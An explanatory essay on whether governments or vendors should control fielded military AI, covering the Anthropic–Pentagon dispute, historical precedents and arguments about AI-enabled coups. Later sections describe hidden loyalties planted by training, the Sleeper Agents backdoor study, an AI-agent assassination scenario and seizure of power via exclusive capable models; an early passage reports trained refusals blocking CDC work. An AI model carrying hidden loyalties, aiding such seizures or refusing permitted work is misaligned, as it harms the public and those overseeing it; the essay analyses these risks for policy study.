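# Who should control AI systems the military has fielded: the government or the vendor

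## What it means to control a fielded AI system

The United States military uses AI models that private companies, called vendors, train and supply either directly or through contractors. US defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude, a large language model (a program that learns from huge amounts of text to produce human-like responses), since 2024. Its vendor, Anthropic, lists intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among Claude's military uses. A model is fielded once it is in actual military use, and someone must then hold the power to switch it off, change it or forbid some of its uses. One side argues that this power should belong to officials who answer to voters and courts. The other side argues that a check on misuse is lost if no developer can refuse the state. These positions were at issue in a 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Department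 of Defense (the Pentagon), which the administration has called the Department of War since September 2025.

Suppose an analyst on a classified network asks Claude Gov, the version of Claude for national security customers, to merge location records and other data into profiles of several million Americans. Anthropic's terms forbid this, and the model may decline because of how Anthropic trained it. If it complies, the analyst has broken the contract, and Anthropic has no direct way of finding out. A monitor on the network gives the prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot read the score and the monitor cannot stop the answer. If the press reports what happened, Anthropic can protest or decline to supply the next model, but it cannot turn off the one it has delivered. The technical details in this hypothetical come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order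 on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which bases many of them on a declaration by an Anthropic executive that the government did not rebut.

Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over two uses of AI, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. Mass domestic surveillance means using AI to collect and combine information about Americans in bulk. AI can make records searchable by person even when there are too many for human analysts to review, and Anthropic argued that existing law was not written with that in mind. Fully autonomous lethal weapons select and attack targets without a person approving the strike. The federal appeals court in Washington explained in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) that for Claude, this would mean identifying an object as a military target, judging that the conditions for attack are met, and launching the weapon.

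### The powers inside "control"

At least seven separate powers go by the name of control, and the analyst's case touches nearly all of them.

- Training shapes what the model tends to do and what it tends to decline. A learned tendency to decline some requests is a trained refusal. It sits in the model's weights, the numbers that fix its behaviour, so it travels with the model wherever the model runs.
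- Contract terms say what the customer may not do. Vendors call these terms a usage policy. By January 2026 Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, and still barred the two contested uses.
- Visibility means access to the prompts, the answers or the logs. A vendor without it cannot tell whether the customer is keeping to the contract.
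- Live blocking stops a single request as it comes in. A separate program, often called a classifier, reads the prompt or the answer and can halt it.
- Switching off ends all use at once.
- Replacement puts a new version in the place of the old one, with new abilities and perhaps new refusals.
- Ending supply means no further versions, no engineers and, where the vendor runs the service, no service.

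A vendor can have some of these forms of control without the others. Commercial Claude comes with trained refusals, live safeguards and a usage policy. The district court found that Claude Gov's usage policy is purely contractual and that Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing it.

*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) approaches control from the state's perspective and divides a military's authority over an AI-supported decision into six parts: what outputs may inform which actions, which model gets which task, which version runs, where the refusals and limits lie, who keeps the logs, and who approves the final action. The paper is conceptual and reports no data, so it is more useful for vocabulary than for evidence, but it identifies a problem that the seven powers miss. An officer can approve every action and still have less authority than it seems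 if the supplier's model has already determined which options the officer sees. For example, an officer who approves a target list has no say over what the model left off it. Wei and Shu also point out that a vendor can gain from being able to end supply without actually doing so, because the possibility of withdrawal gives it bargaining power once a military has built its routines around one model.

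Trained refusals are the least familiar power here and the hardest to inspect. They are statistical tendencies, so nobody can get a complete list of what the model will decline by examining its weights, the way both parties can read a contract clause. Some of Anthropic's training teaches the model to refuse narrow tasks, such as making biological or nuclear weapons. Other parts, according to the D.C. Circuit appeals court, teach broad principles, including respect for privacy and political freedom. Testing for the narrow refusals is fairly easy, but it is much harder to predict how the model will apply a broad principle in an unusual operation.

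Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports the Pentagon's argument that the software could contain "red line" restrictions the government doesn't know about. Anthropic's lawyer answered that the company had no ability to alter its tools without the military's permission. That is a good answer to the fear of later tampering, but a weaker one to the fear that refusals were already in the weights at delivery. The remedy for that second fear is testing. The Pentagon tests each new model before approving it, using prompts that imitate real work, but these tests cover only the situations that somebody thought to include.

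Refusals have gotten in the way of government users. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, was using the commercial version of Claude, and the model refused some of its prompts. Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's mission. The district court attributed the refusals to the agency's use of a general commercial model instead of the tailored one. The national security version exists partly for this reason. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* describes models built on feedback from government customers to meet their operational needs. A vendor can therefore change how its model treats a given customer, but the customer has to ask the vendor to do it, and the Pentagon objects to this dependence.

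### Three ways of delivery

Who ends up with which power depends mostly on where the model runs and who operates the software around it.

If the vendor serves the model from its own cloud, every prompt passes through systems that the vendor runs. The fullest public description of such an arrangement is OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which is the company's own account of its Pentagon contract. OpenAI says that it keeps full discretion over its "safety stack" (the safeguards around the model), runs and updates the classifiers, keeps security-cleared staff involved, and could terminate the contract if the government broke the terms. But the technical ability to block a request does not by itself give the vendor the right to do so. The contract language that OpenAI published lets the Pentagon use the system for all lawful purposes, subject to stated limits. If a classifier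 blocked a request that the Pentagon considered lawful, the two sides would have to settle whether the contract allowed the vendor to block it.

OpenAI also claims that cloud delivery rules out fully autonomous weapons, since these would need "edge" deployment, with the model running on the device itself. This is persuasive for a weapon that must work with its communications jammed, but less so for one that keeps a data link, since it could in principle use a remote model.

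The second arrangement is the one in the analyst's case. The vendor hands over a finished model, and the government or a contractor installs it on a network where the vendor has no presence. Claude Gov reaches the Pentagon this way, through partner platforms and outside cloud providers, so the word "cloud" in a contract does not settle who is in control. The delivered model is static, meaning its weights do not change after delivery. It cannot be patched like ordinary software, so a vendor that wants different behaviour has to train a complete replacement, which the customer then tests and may turn down. Although the weights are fixed, the model can still handle one prompt well and the next one badly.

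Under this arrangement, the vendor has nearly all of its technical influence before delivery. In the litigation, the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), and the argument moved to training and future updates. The customer's control is also limited, because a working copy of a model does not come with the skill or the legal right to modify it. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* treats the Pentagon's need for AI systems that it can modify and upgrade as a question of intellectual property rights.

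Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. A military can load such a model onto a laptop, a vehicle or a drone, and the developer may never know. The licence may forbid certain uses, but the developer cannot see what happens on the device or switch the model off. Anyone with the weights can also train the model further to weaken its trained refusals. Open weights and on-device use do not have to go together, since a vendor could install a closed model on a drone and an agency could run an open one in a data centre. The original developer has the least control when the two are combined.

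| Power | Vendor's own cloud | Static model on a government or contractor network | Open weights on a device |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training behaviour | Vendor | Vendor, up to delivery | Developer, up to publication; then whoever holds the weights |
| Setting contract terms | Vendor and customer, by negotiation | Vendor and customer, but the vendor cannot enforce the terms technically | Developer, through a licence it can hardly police |
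| Seeing use | Vendor and customer, as far as the contract allows | Customer or its contractor | User |
| Blocking a request live | Vendor; the customer can add its own filters | Customer or its contractor | User |
| Switching off | Vendor or customer | Customer or its contractor | User |
| Replacing the version | Vendor, unless the contract fixes a version | Vendor trains the new model; customer decides whether to install it | User |
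| Ending supply | Vendor, and the service stops | Vendor can withhold new models; the installed copy still runs | Developer can stop publishing; existing copies still run |

The table shows what each party is technically able to do. A contract can change the entries in the first column considerably, for instance by requiring the vendor to give notice before it suspends service. It can change the last column much less, because the developer and the military may have no contract there.

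### Malfunction and misuse

People want control over a fielded system to prevent two kinds of harm, malfunction and misuse. A malfunction is an outcome that nobody in the chain of command wanted, such as a model mistaking a bus for a troop carrier. Language models can depart from the aims of the people who trained them, and the risk grows when they act with little supervision. Misuse occurs when the system does what those in command deliberately ask of it and the request itself is harmful. The Pentagon and Anthropic disagree partly over whether a lawful order can count as misuse. The Pentagon demands "any lawful use", which would make the law the only limit, while Anthropic holds that the law on surveillance has fallen behind the technology.

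When a system malfunctions, everyone involved wants it to stop, so the important questions are who will notice the fault soonest and who knows how to repair it. A commander with an off switch is well placed to notice it, and the vendor is often better placed to repair it. When a system is misused, that shared interest disappears because the people with the off switch are the ones giving the orders, and the switch doesn't protect anyone from them. Protection has to come from someone outside their authority who can see the misuse and can refuse to take part, stop it or expose it. A vendor that can do any of these three things provides a vendor check.

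A control that works against one kind of harm, malfunction or abuse, can be useless against the other. Testing before deployment is a good way to find malfunctions, but a Pentagon test team has no reason to fail a model for being good at an abusive task, and might well record a refusal as a defect. A human who approves each strike can catch a misidentified target, given enough time and information, but will stop an unlawful strike only if willing to disobey.

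Vendor checks have the opposite weakness. A live filter or remote switch controlled by the vendor could interrupt an abuse that no officer would interrupt, but it could also raise a false alarm or cut off service at the wrong moment. According to Steptoe's summary of the case, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the Pentagon said it feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during active operations. The commander in such an operation would consider a refusal a malfunction even if it worked exactly as the vendor intended, while the vendor may consider it the only safeguard against misuse. More engineering can make refusals more accurate, but it cannot settle whether the commander or the vendor is right about a given order.

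The two contested uses also don't correspond exactly to the two harms. Anthropic's stated objection to autonomous weapons was mainly about malfunction. According to the district court, Anthropic believed Claude could not yet do the job reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. Its objection to mass surveillance was mainly about what a working system would make possible, though it also warned that Claude might collect more about Americans than the user intended. A more reliable model would largely address the first objection, but it would make the surveillance problem worse because it would be more useful to an official who meant to abuse it.

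## Before 2025: suppliers who refused, and weapons the state kept to itself

Governments argued over who should be able to start and stop powerful weapons long before they fielded AI. Four cases are relevant to the present dispute: American nuclear weapons, Google's withdrawal from a drone-video project, SpaceX's satellite service in Ukraine, and the F-35 fighters the United States sells to its allies.

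### Nuclear weapons

In the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the US Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission and made it the sole owner of fissile material and of every plant that could make enough of it for a bomb. The President appointed the commission's five members, and the Senate confirmed them. Private firms could run the plants under contract but had to accept frequent inspections. Congress also revoked patents on inventions useful only for making fissile material or atomic weapons, and promised to compensate the holders. A company that disliked the government's plans for the bomb could withdraw its engineers, but it had no product of its own to withhold.

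Congress divided control of nuclear weapons within the government. The Atomic Energy Commission designed, built and stored the weapons, while the armed forces planned for their use. The commission needed the President's consent at least once a year to keep making weapons, and the President could order it to hand some over to the armed forces. The commission also had to keep a committee of military representatives informed, and the service secretaries could take that committee's objections to the President.

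The armed forces disliked this arrangement, for reasons that resemble the Pentagon's case against vendors today. In a 1948 memorandum, reproduced in the Department of Defense's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), they argued for "unity of command", a single chain of authority from the President to the units that would fight. They warned that a function with "two masters" could fail through confusion even when nobody acted in bad faith. Officers also argued that crews could not rely on a weapon they had never handled or repaired. Norris Bradbury, who directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, replied that the bombs were too complicated for the military to maintain, much as a vendor might claim to understand its model better than the customer does. President Truman sided with the commission in July 1948, a month into the Soviet blockade of Berlin, and called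 custody of atomic weapons "the proper function of the civil authorities".

Civilian custody then eroded over nineteen years. By 1950, military technicians were already doing most of the inspection and maintenance, and at one storage site eleven commission employees worked beside about 500 military personnel. In 1951 Truman sent nuclear components to Guam under military custody. The commission's chairman learned of the transfer request on his own, and Truman had already decided by the time the chairman reached the White House.

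President Eisenhower ruled in 1955 that the most powerful weapons should stay in the commission's custody even aboard warships. Stationing civilians on ships proved impractical, so from 1956 the commanding officer of the ship or base served as the commission's custodian. This met the legal requirement, but the custodian was now the same officer whom civilian custody was supposed to restrain. Early in the Kennedy administration, White House aide Samuel Belk sent the national security adviser a paper that put the commission's remaining share at less than 10 percent of the stockpile (*Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15*). The commission gave up the last finished weapons in 1967, after calculating that the change would cut 36 posts and save $293,000 a year.

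The historian Alex Wellerstein (2012), in *The Custody Dispute Over the Bomb*, attributes this shift to the growing Soviet threat, later commissioners who fought less hard for custody, and changes in the weapons, rather than to any single decision. Some early bombs had removable nuclear cores, so civilians could keep the core while the military held the rest. Sealed designs made that split impossible. Wellerstein adds that designers could have kept the parts separable if civilian custody had been the main concern. Similarly, engineers who choose an AI system's architecture for speed or convenience may also be deciding whether anyone outside the chain of command can share control of it.

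As physical custody of nuclear weapons weakened, it was partly replaced by permissive action links, locks that keep a weapon from working until someone enters the right code. Kennedy ordered these locks for all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, both American and allied, in *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962). The computer scientist Steven Bellovin writes in *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (2004) that the original worry was about allies. The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, reports that Kennedy had wondered whether US control over weapons assigned to allies "actually conformed to law".

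Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, listed four things that a lock might achieve:

- stop a mentally disturbed individual from firing the weapon;
- meet the legal and political requirements of US control;
- prevent American or allied forces from using the weapon without authority in a crisis;
- keep the weapon useless to a group or foreign power that seized it.

Wiesner expected the available hardware to protect well against a disturbed individual and to deter unauthorised use by troops. He did not think it could fully protect a seized weapon, which would need a mechanism to destroy it if anyone tampered with the lock. Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had recommended electronic devices after inspecting NATO sites, but then worried that the government might install them in every weapons system before anyone had experience of operating them.

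This kind of lock only protects against people who don't have the code. Wiesner noted that any level of command could hold the code, and that giving it to the American custodian in the field would restore the readiness and control that existed before the lock. Officials could therefore tighten or loosen control without rebuilding the weapon. They could not use the lock to restrain the President, who alone can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service, and whose order neither Congress nor the military can overrule. Officers must follow legal orders, and the research service expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to a refusal. The 1946 law did not divide this decision either. Its clause on military applications covers physical access to the weapons, as The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy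 Act of 1946* explains, and does not mention their use.

Nuclear weapons control is therefore a strong precedent for preventing accidents and misuse by subordinates, but a weak one for preventing misuse by the person at the top. Wiesner's lock also kept the whole code within one chain of command, so splitting the power to stop an AI system among several parties would require a different design.

The comparison with AI fails in several ways. A warhead is a physical object that can sit unused for decades, so an official can count it, guard it and release its arming code once. Military staff may send a language model thousands of requests a day, and no senior official could approve each one. Anyone who has a model's weights can copy them. The government paid for the bomb and owned the factories, whereas private investors paid for most of today's leading models, which vendors sell mainly to civilians.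 To own AI the way it owned the bomb in 1946, the government would have to take over a large commercial industry.

### Google and Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones were recording more video than analysts could watch. The project used computer vision, software that recognises objects in images, to pick out vehicles, buildings and other things for a person to review. Google helped under a contract it had not publicised, and the news site Gizmodo revealed its role in March 2018. Google said the technology flagged images for human review and was for "non-offensive uses only".

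Many employees found that distinction unconvincing, since identifying an object can be the first step toward attacking it. More than 3,000 of them signed a letter asking Google to leave the project and promise never to build warfare technology, and about a dozen resigned. On 1 June 2018 Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it expired the next year. A week later Google published AI principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms, but the company said it would keep working with the military in other areas.

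Google's refusal did not stop the military from using the technology. The company kept working until its contract ran out, so it never interrupted the project, and other companies, including Anduril and Palantir, took on Maven work. In February 2024, a technology official at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, told Bloomberg that Maven's algorithms had helped to find targets for more than 85 airstrikes that month. A few months later, the Army awarded Palantir a contract worth up to $480 million for the Maven Smart System, the software that grew out of the project. By February 2025, when Google removed its pledge on weapons and surveillance, the technology had moved closer to what the protesters had feared.

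The leak and the protest let outsiders argue about a program that few of them had heard of. Google's managers had wanted the contract, and the pressure against it came from their own staff. So a check by vendors may depend on engineers who are willing to object and journalists who report their objections. This protection is haphazard because it works only when employees know what the customer is doing, and engineers who build a model for a classified network may never find out.

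Maven is also weak evidence of what a vendor can achieve by staying and setting conditions, because Google left. Anthropic wanted to keep supplying the Pentagon under a usage policy with two exceptions. In 2018, many companies could build software to recognise objects in drone video, but only a few can train a leading language model, so a refusal by one of them removes more of the supply. This advantage lasts only until a comparable competitor agrees to do the work.

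### Starlink near Crimea

Starlink, a satellite internet service owned by Elon Musk's SpaceX, became part of Ukraine's military communications within weeks of the Russian invasion in February 2022. Ukrainian forces used it to coordinate units and control drones. Ground troops could not easily replace it, and SpaceX could decide where it worked.

In September 2022 Ukraine sent explosive sea drones toward the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea. The drones relied on Starlink and lost their connection as they approached. Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023) originally reported that Musk had secretly told engineers to turn off coverage near the Crimean coast during the attack. After an excerpt appeared, Musk denied this, writing that the service had never been active there and that SpaceX had received an emergency request to activate it as far as Sevastopol. He refused because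 he thought SpaceX would become complicit in "a major act of war". Isaacson then corrected his account, saying that the Ukrainians had believed coverage reached Crimea and that he had wrongly dated the policy of not providing it there to the night of the attack.

The correction matters to the question of control because cutting off a working service mid-operation is the sabotage that commanders fear from a vendor, while declining to extend a service is closer to an ordinary refusal to supply. For the crews, though, the result was much the same, because they had planned an attack around a connection that was not there and nobody had made the limit clear to them.

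Musk's explanation also changed over time. He had cited his fear of escalation, but later added that US sanctions covering Crimea kept SpaceX from turning on the service without government approval, and that he would have obeyed an order from the President. If so, the US government influenced the outcome in a way the early accounts missed. SpaceX may also have cut existing service elsewhere. Reuters reported in July 2025, citing people familiar with the matter, that Musk had ordered coverage cut in parts of southern Ukraine during a counteroffensive in late September 2022. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

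This is the strongest evidence in the four cases for keeping such decisions out of private hands. A businessman judged the risk of nuclear escalation for a country at war whose voters could not hold him to account. His judgment is also open to question. Ukraine attacked the fleet at Sevastopol with sea and air drones on 29 October 2022, and Russia responded by suspending its part in a grain-export agreement for a few days. That doesn't prove the September attack would have been safe, but it weakens the prediction that a strike on the fleet would start a much larger war.

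In the same month as the failed attack, SpaceX told the Pentagon that it could not pay for Ukraine's service indefinitely. Musk withdrew the demand in October, after the press reported it. The episode fits Wei and Shu's point that a supplier can gain bargaining power simply because it might withdraw. In June 2023 the Pentagon confirmed that it had a contract with SpaceX for Starlink service in Ukraine. It withheld the terms for security reasons, so the public cannot tell whether the contract lets officials decide where the service works. A paid contract gives the customer a legal claim against the supplier, but SpaceX still operated the satellites.

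Starlink is comparable to a model that runs in the vendor's own cloud, but it is a poor guide to Claude Gov, which Anthropic cannot reach after delivery. Musk was also refusing a foreign government, under American sanctions law, and the US government could have told SpaceX what it wanted. When a US vendor refuses the Pentagon, the government that would normally settle the question is a party to the dispute.

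### Allied buyers and the F-35

Most countries that buy advanced weapons depend on a foreign supplier and on that supplier's government. The F-35 fighter, which the American company Lockheed Martin builds, is a good example because much of its value lies in software. Before a mission, the aircraft needs data files that help it recognise enemy radars and other threats. American and allied staff prepare many of these files at laboratories on an air base in Florida. Operators also share an international supply of spare parts. The United States has refused to give its partners general access to the source code.

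In March 2025 the Trump administration briefly suspended intelligence sharing with Ukraine, and European newspapers revived a rumour that Washington could disable an ally's F-35s with a "kill switch". The Pentagon office that runs the F-35 programme denied that the switch exists, and the head of Belgium's armed forces said that the F-35 was not a remote-controlled aircraft. Neither is neutral, since one sells the aircraft and the other has bought it. But nobody has published evidence of a switch, and the US government has simpler ways to put pressure on an ally.

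The United States has openly used some of these methods. In 2019 it expelled Turkey from the F-35 programme for buying a Russian air-defence system and kept the aircraft Turkey had ordered. After Iran's 1979 revolution, it stopped supplying parts for the F-14 fighters Iran already had. Iran kept some of them flying for decades by stripping parts from others, making its own and buying on the black market. A buyer that loses its supply of parts can therefore keep equipment working for a long time, though less of it each year. Cutting off data can take effect much sooner. During the 2025 suspension, the satellite company Maxar confirmed that the US government had blocked Ukrainian accounts on a government service that provided Maxar's images.

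In the 1960s, the United States also put actual locks, called permissive action links, on American nuclear weapons that allied forces were to use, but those weapons remained legally in American custody. An ally that buys an F-35 owns the aircraft, so a hidden lock would be a much more serious breach of trust.

Buyers can protect themselves in some ways. In 2006 Britain threatened to leave the programme unless it received enough technical information to operate and maintain the aircraft independently, and it signed the next agreement only after the United States gave assurances on this. Israel won permission to install its own electronic systems. Both countries bargained before they were fully committed, when a refusal to buy would still have hurt the seller.

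An allied military that uses an American AI model has a similar problem, because the US government can exert control through the vendor. If the model runs in an American cloud, Washington may be able to order the company to end the service. A model installed on the ally's own computers would keep working, and unlike a fighter jet it needs no spare parts from its maker, but it would fall behind newer models. Such a buyer may care less about whether the vendor or the Pentagon wins an American dispute than about having a model that neither can withdraw.

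### Whether states always take control

In *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, Grogan (2026) argues that whenever a technology with both civilian and military uses has significantly changed the power of states, governments have brought its national security uses under their authority. His examples include nuclear technology, the internet, space launch, telecommunications and cryptography. He concludes that AI companies were mistaken to think their usage policies would exempt them.

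The claim has some force, since governments built separate classified networks even after the internet became commercial, and they regulate private rocket launches. But Grogan's paper is a single-author preprint with a short list of examples and no systematic search for exceptions. One of its examples, encryption, also counts against the claim. Governments classified encryption as a munition and demanded access to keys, but Grogan writes that the technology then spread "beyond regulatory reach".

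Whether the claim holds depends largely on how one reads "in national security applications". If it means only that a government chooses what its own forces use, it is true of Maven, where the Pentagon found other suppliers, but Google never denied that the Pentagon could do so. None of the four cases supports the stronger claim that governments eventually force unwilling private owners to supply a technology on the state's terms. A government programme developed American nuclear weapons, so there was no commercial owner to overrule, although Congress did cancel some private patents. In Ukraine, the Pentagon signed a contract with SpaceX and left Musk in control of the network.

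The F-35 complicates the general rule that states take control of strategic technology, because its buyers are also states. The US government has extensive control over the aircraft's software and supply, which leaves its allies with less. The rule cannot hold for every state at once when one government's control makes others dependent on it. Grogan proposes that a government hold open weights, because no vendor can withdraw them. That would help an allied buyer as much as the Pentagon, if an open model were good enough for the work.

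Even if Grogan is right about what governments will do, that doesn't mean one official should hold all the powers they acquire. In 1946 Congress took complete control of atomic weapons but placed them with a civilian commission, under a public law that the armed forces could contest and a later Congress could amend. The commission lost custody through a series of presidential orders and working agreements, several of them secret at the time, and Congress never had to vote to end the commission's custody.

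## 2024 to January 2026: the argument that AI frees rulers from needing cooperation

An American President can order a nuclear strike alone, but officers and crews have to carry it out. Most other uses of state force depend on many more people. Between 2024 and January 2026, several writers argued that AI could end this dependence, because a leader who commands obedient machines needs the consent of fewer people. Their argument is the main reason to want someone outside the government to be able to refuse its demands, and it is also a reason to be wary of the companies that build the machines.

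### Why rulers have needed other people

The argument has four steps:

1. Anyone who wants to take or keep power unlawfully needs soldiers, police, officials and technicians to do the work.
2. These people can refuse, leak the plan or resign, and if enough of them do, the plan fails.
3. AI systems become able to do the same work, and they obey whoever commands them.
4. That commander then needs fewer people, so fewer people are in a position to stop the plan.

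History supports the claim that rulers depend on cooperation. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners sent tanks into Moscow and planned to storm the parliament building, where Boris Yeltsin was leading the resistance. Special forces commanders declined to attack, and the coup collapsed within three days. Surveillance has also needed people. In 1989, East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 full-time employees, roughly one for every 180 inhabitants, in addition to its informants.

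But refusal often fails. In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian, who commanded one of China's best army corps, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. His superiors removed him, a court later sent him to prison, and the corps entered the city under other officers. A ruler can replace a few objectors, so refusal is a protection only when so many refuse that replacing them all at once is difficult.

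*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025), a law review article, adds that fear of punishment, as well as conscience, restrains officials. American officials who conspire to deprive people of their constitutional rights commit a federal crime and in the most extreme cases can face the death penalty. An AI system has no career or freedom to lose. Unless its developers train it to respect the law for its own sake, its only reason to obey the law is to keep its master out of trouble, which the article compares to a drug smuggler keeping to the speed limit.

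A good reply to this argument is that people plotting a coup need cooperation too. In 1973 Chile's armed forces overthrew Salvador Allende, the elected president. An army of machines that obeyed only the president would not have overthrown him. Replacing soldiers with obedient AI therefore makes a coup by the officers less likely and a seizure of power by the head of government more likely. The US armed forces have never overthrown a president, so Americans would gain little from the added protection against coups while still bearing the risk that a president seizes power.

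### How a small group could use AI to seize power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, gives the fullest version of the argument. It considers future AI that outperforms the best human experts at tasks such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber attack, and describes three ways such AI could help a small group take over a country.

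One way for a leader to avoid needing other people's cooperation is to build an AI workforce that is loyal only to that leader. A human officer is loyal to the commander, the constitution, the service and the soldiers in the unit. A leader who replaces that officer with an AI system can have it built to obey one person, and can present the change to the public as a gain in efficiency.

O'Keefe and colleagues give a military example set in 2032. A President is losing her re-election campaign. Her AI advisers can pass her orders directly down the chain of command, a system meant for crises in which she cannot reach the defense secretary. She secretly uses one of the advisers to order a team of AI cyber agents to kill her opponent. The agents study his travel plans, take control of his self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge in Michigan. They disguise the attack by imitating the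 coding style of foreign hackers.

The scenario was inspired by Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent in *Trump v. United States* (2024), in which the Supreme Court gave presidents absolute immunity from prosecution for acts within their exclusive constitutional powers. Lawyers disagree about whether that immunity would cover such an order. According to O'Keefe and colleagues, the order would be unlawful even if nobody could prosecute the President for it, so a soldier would have a duty to disobey. They also think the mere possibility of immunity could embolden a President to give the order.

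A hidden loyalty is harder to guard against. Here, someone secretly trains a model to serve a person other than its apparent master. Suppose a company's chief executive has a few engineers train the software in its autonomous vehicles to obey him when it receives a certain signal, and an army then buys several thousand of the vehicles. They pass every acceptance test because no tester knows the signal. Davidson and colleagues also describe a slower route, in which AI systems do most of the research at an AI company. A loyalty planted in one generation of models could then pass to the next, with few people in a position to notice, until a later model reaches the military.

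Experiments support part of this. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. This shows that a hidden response to a simple cue can survive such training, but it does not show that anyone could hide a loyalty broad enough to guide a coup.

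In a later exercise, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) tested whether four teams of outsiders could find a model's concealed aim. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found it. The fourth team could only send prompts and read the answers, and it failed. This was one small exercise, but a military that tests models with prompts alone has the same handicap as the fourth team.

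The remaining danger is exclusive access to a very capable system. Suppose a new model is far better than any human at finding flaws in computer networks, and for several months only the staff of a defense secretary's private office can use it. They could search the army's communications network for weaknesses and, on the day of a coup, cut off the units most likely to resist. Congress could not object to a capability it did not know about, and nobody else would have a comparable system to defend the network.

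These methods can work together. For instance, the head of a company with exclusive access to a strong research model could use it to design a hidden loyalty that human testers would miss.

### Which steps are forecasts

There is historical evidence that rulers need cooperation, but the claim that AI will do the work of the people who now provide it is mostly a forecast. O'Keefe and colleagues called the AI agents of 2025 "brittle and unreliable in various respects" and aimed their proposal at later systems that could do anything a person can do at a computer. Agents have improved a good deal since, so that description is dated. But many of the tasks in a coup are physical, such as holding the television station and guarding prisoners, and no country has a robot army that could do them without people.

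A plotter may not need to replace everyone, though. Davidson and colleagues point out that a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup when the rest of the armed forces stood aside. Surveillance needs even less automation, because the work consists of reading and matching records, which language models already do. AI is therefore closer to replacing the people who carry out mass surveillance than the people who use weapons.

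The argument also assumes that AI systems will obey, but capable models can be trained to refuse. A leader who wants a model that never refuses needs either a developer willing to build one or the model's weights and enough skill to train the refusals out.

The danger from exclusive access depends on how large a lead one group could gain. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers whether powerful AI would let the United States dominate other countries. It calls the necessary capabilities speculative and notes that a dominant state would also have to be safe from devastating retaliation. These doubts apply only partly to a seizure of power at home, which doesn't require neutralising a foreign nuclear arsenal. It does require a lead over other institutions in the same country, and that lead disappears if several of them have similar models.

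A reader's comment on the LessWrong post of *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that anyone who uses AI to seize power has to trust it with the task and cannot easily have people supervise it at the same time. If the AI has aims of its own, the plotter may have handed power to the machine. This risk might deter a careful plotter, but it also exposes everyone else to the worst kind of malfunction if someone attempts a coup.

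### The danger from the company

Davidson and colleagues see the greatest risk in three groups: the leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials. The first group runs the companies that could refuse if vendors kept a say over military use, so the argument cannot support a general transfer of power from governments to vendors. Chief executives answer to boards and shareholders, and voters cannot remove them.

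A company also has some advantages over a government that wanted to misuse the same model. It trains the model, so it is in the best position to plant a hidden loyalty, and it has each new version first. An insider might not need the chief executive's authority, since a few engineers with access to the training process could add a loyalty that their managers never discover. Nobody has produced evidence that any vendor has done this to a fielded model.

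A company has no soldiers and no legal power to arrest anyone, so a plotter inside it would have to use someone else's weapons or build new ones in secret. The danger grows with each military system that runs on the company's models. Even a static model could have a hidden loyalty when it is installed on a classified network, where an accomplice could give the signal that activates it.

The Pentagon's complaint that Claude might contain undisclosed "red lines" is a mild form of the worry about secret loyalties. Secret refusals and secret loyalties are both trained into a model, but a refusal can let the vendor stop an operation, while a loyalty can let it start one.

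It therefore makes sense to treat a vendor's power to withhold its work differently from a power to direct the customer's systems. A company that can only decline to supply a model cannot use it to arrest a senator. Withholding can still do harm, as the Ukrainian crews off Crimea found when their drones lost the Starlink connection. During a coup, a vendor with a live switch could shut off service to the troops defending the elected government and leave it on for the plotters, which it could not do if it had supplied a static model.

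Promises by company leaders offer limited protection. Patell and Guest write that American assurances to rival states are hard to believe because the people who made them may leave, or may change their minds once overwhelming power comes within reach. A penalty that seems heavy today may also look small beside what they could gain by breaking the promise. The same reasons apply equally to a chief executive or a President who promises never to abuse a model.

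To keep any one group from holding all the power, Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI companies audit their models for secret loyalties and share their most capable systems with several parties, and that governments buy AI for critical functions from more than one supplier. They also argue that leaders have reason to agree to these protections early, while nobody knows who would be in a position to carry out a coup.

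### A model that disobeys unlawful orders

O'Keefe and colleagues propose to restore the possibility of refusal by building "law-following" AI, which serves its user loyally but declines to break the law on the user's behalf, as a soldier should. They call a system that is loyal without this limit an "AI henchman". Their proposal is strictest for government work, where they would bar any AI agent from certain posts unless it had first been shown to follow the law. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) also call for this verification before a government entrusts agents with its powers.

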